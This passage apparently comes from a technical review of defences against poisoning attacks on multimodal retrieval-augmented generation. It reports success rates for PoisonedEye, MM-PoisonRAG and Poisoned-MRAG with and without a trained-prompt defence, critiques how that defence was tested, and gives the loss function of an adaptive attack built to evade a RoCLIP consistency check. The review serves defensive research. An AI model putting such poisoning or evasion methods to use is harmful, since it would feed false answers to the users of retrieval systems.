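The table shows results for an OpenCLIP retriever and a LLaVA generator. PoisonedEye, a 2025 attack, aims one poisoned entry at the middle of a class of photographs, much like a concept-specific hub. The last column gives the share of defended answers that matched the answers the generator gave without an attack.

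| Attack and questions | Poisoned entry first, before | Poisoned entry first, after | Attacker's answer, before | Attacker's answer, after | Answer unaffected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, Places365 | 82.3% | 6.7% | 81.2% | 6.7% | 93.2% |
| PoisonedEye, ImageNet | 71.4% | 4.4% | 62.7% | 4.4% | 95.4% |
| MM-PoisonRAG global attack, WebQA | 73.0% | 0.3% | 87.0% | 0.6% | 80.2% |
| Poisoned-MRAG clean-label, InfoSeek | 100% | 18.0% | 60.0% | 12.0% | 70.0% |

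The automated attacker imitated only PoisonedEye during training, so the last two rows show some protection against unfamiliar attacks. Injecting ten poisoned entries instead of one made almost no difference on Places365.

But Liu, Lai and colleagues tested the defence on poisoned entries made by the original attack methods, and report none optimised against the trained prompts. The tests therefore seem to measure how well attacks on the original retriever transfer to a modified one. With AudioCLIP, ordinary further training was already enough to prevent transfer.

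The very low figures for MM-PoisonRAG's global attack fit this explanation, because Ha and colleagues found that their global images transferred worse than their local ones. A useful control would be to train the same prompts on data with no poisoned entries and measure how much protection remains. A white-box attack on the finished retriever would be even more informative.

The defence may also make some searches less accurate. Measured with the original encoder, the top three entries the defence retrieved on WebQA were on average 69.5% as similar to the query as those the undefended system retrieved. On the other datasets, this figure was between 92.9% and 99.2%.

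The average time per query on Places365 rose from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds. The increase is surprising because an operator can embed the gallery in advance and the prompts add only a few vectors per layer. The measured time may include re-embedding entries during each search. If so, a system with stored embeddings would be much faster.

### Checking whether entries agree

A mismatch between image and text may reveal a poisoned pair. Liu, Lai and colleagues compared DSPrompt with a check based on RoCLIP, a 2023 training method. This check pairs each retrieved image with the most similar text in the database, which may replace a false caption with a genuine one.

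The developers of PoisonedEye had already prepared an adaptive attack on this check, and Liu, Lai and colleagues used it in their tests. It minimises

0.6 × (distance from query to poisoned pair)² + 0.4 × (distance from poisoned image to its text)²

where all distances are between embeddings. The second term keeps the image close to its false caption, so that the check picks the attacker's text again. RoCLIP still lowered the share of attacker's answers from 81.2% to 26.0% on Places365 and from 62.7% to 32.3% on ImageNet. Against clean-label pairs, whose images and texts match by design, it lowered the share only from 60% to 58%. It also made queries about three times as slow as with no defence.

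Dirty-label pairs should be easier to catch this way, but these tests didn't include them.

Another approach compares the retrieved entries with one another. Liu, Lai and colleagues mention IRAG, a 2026 defence that checks whether images and texts match and uses several references to separate out harmful entries. They point out that IRAG needs several references for every query, and a knowledge base may not have that many for less common subjects.

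Agreement among retrieved entries can favour the attacker. In the undefended dirty-label tests, a majority vote would have accepted the false answer every time, because all three entries were poisoned. The operator should therefore count independent sources rather than entries, which requires recording where each entry came from.

With such a record, the operator could allow only one entry per source in each set of results. If all five pairs came from one account, only one would reach the generator. The attack would then probably succeed about as often as it did after duplicate removal, which also left one dirty-label pair among three entries. An attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

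Recording sources also helps after an attack. An operator who finds one poisoned pair can use the record to remove everything else from the same account, including entries for questions nobody has asked yet.
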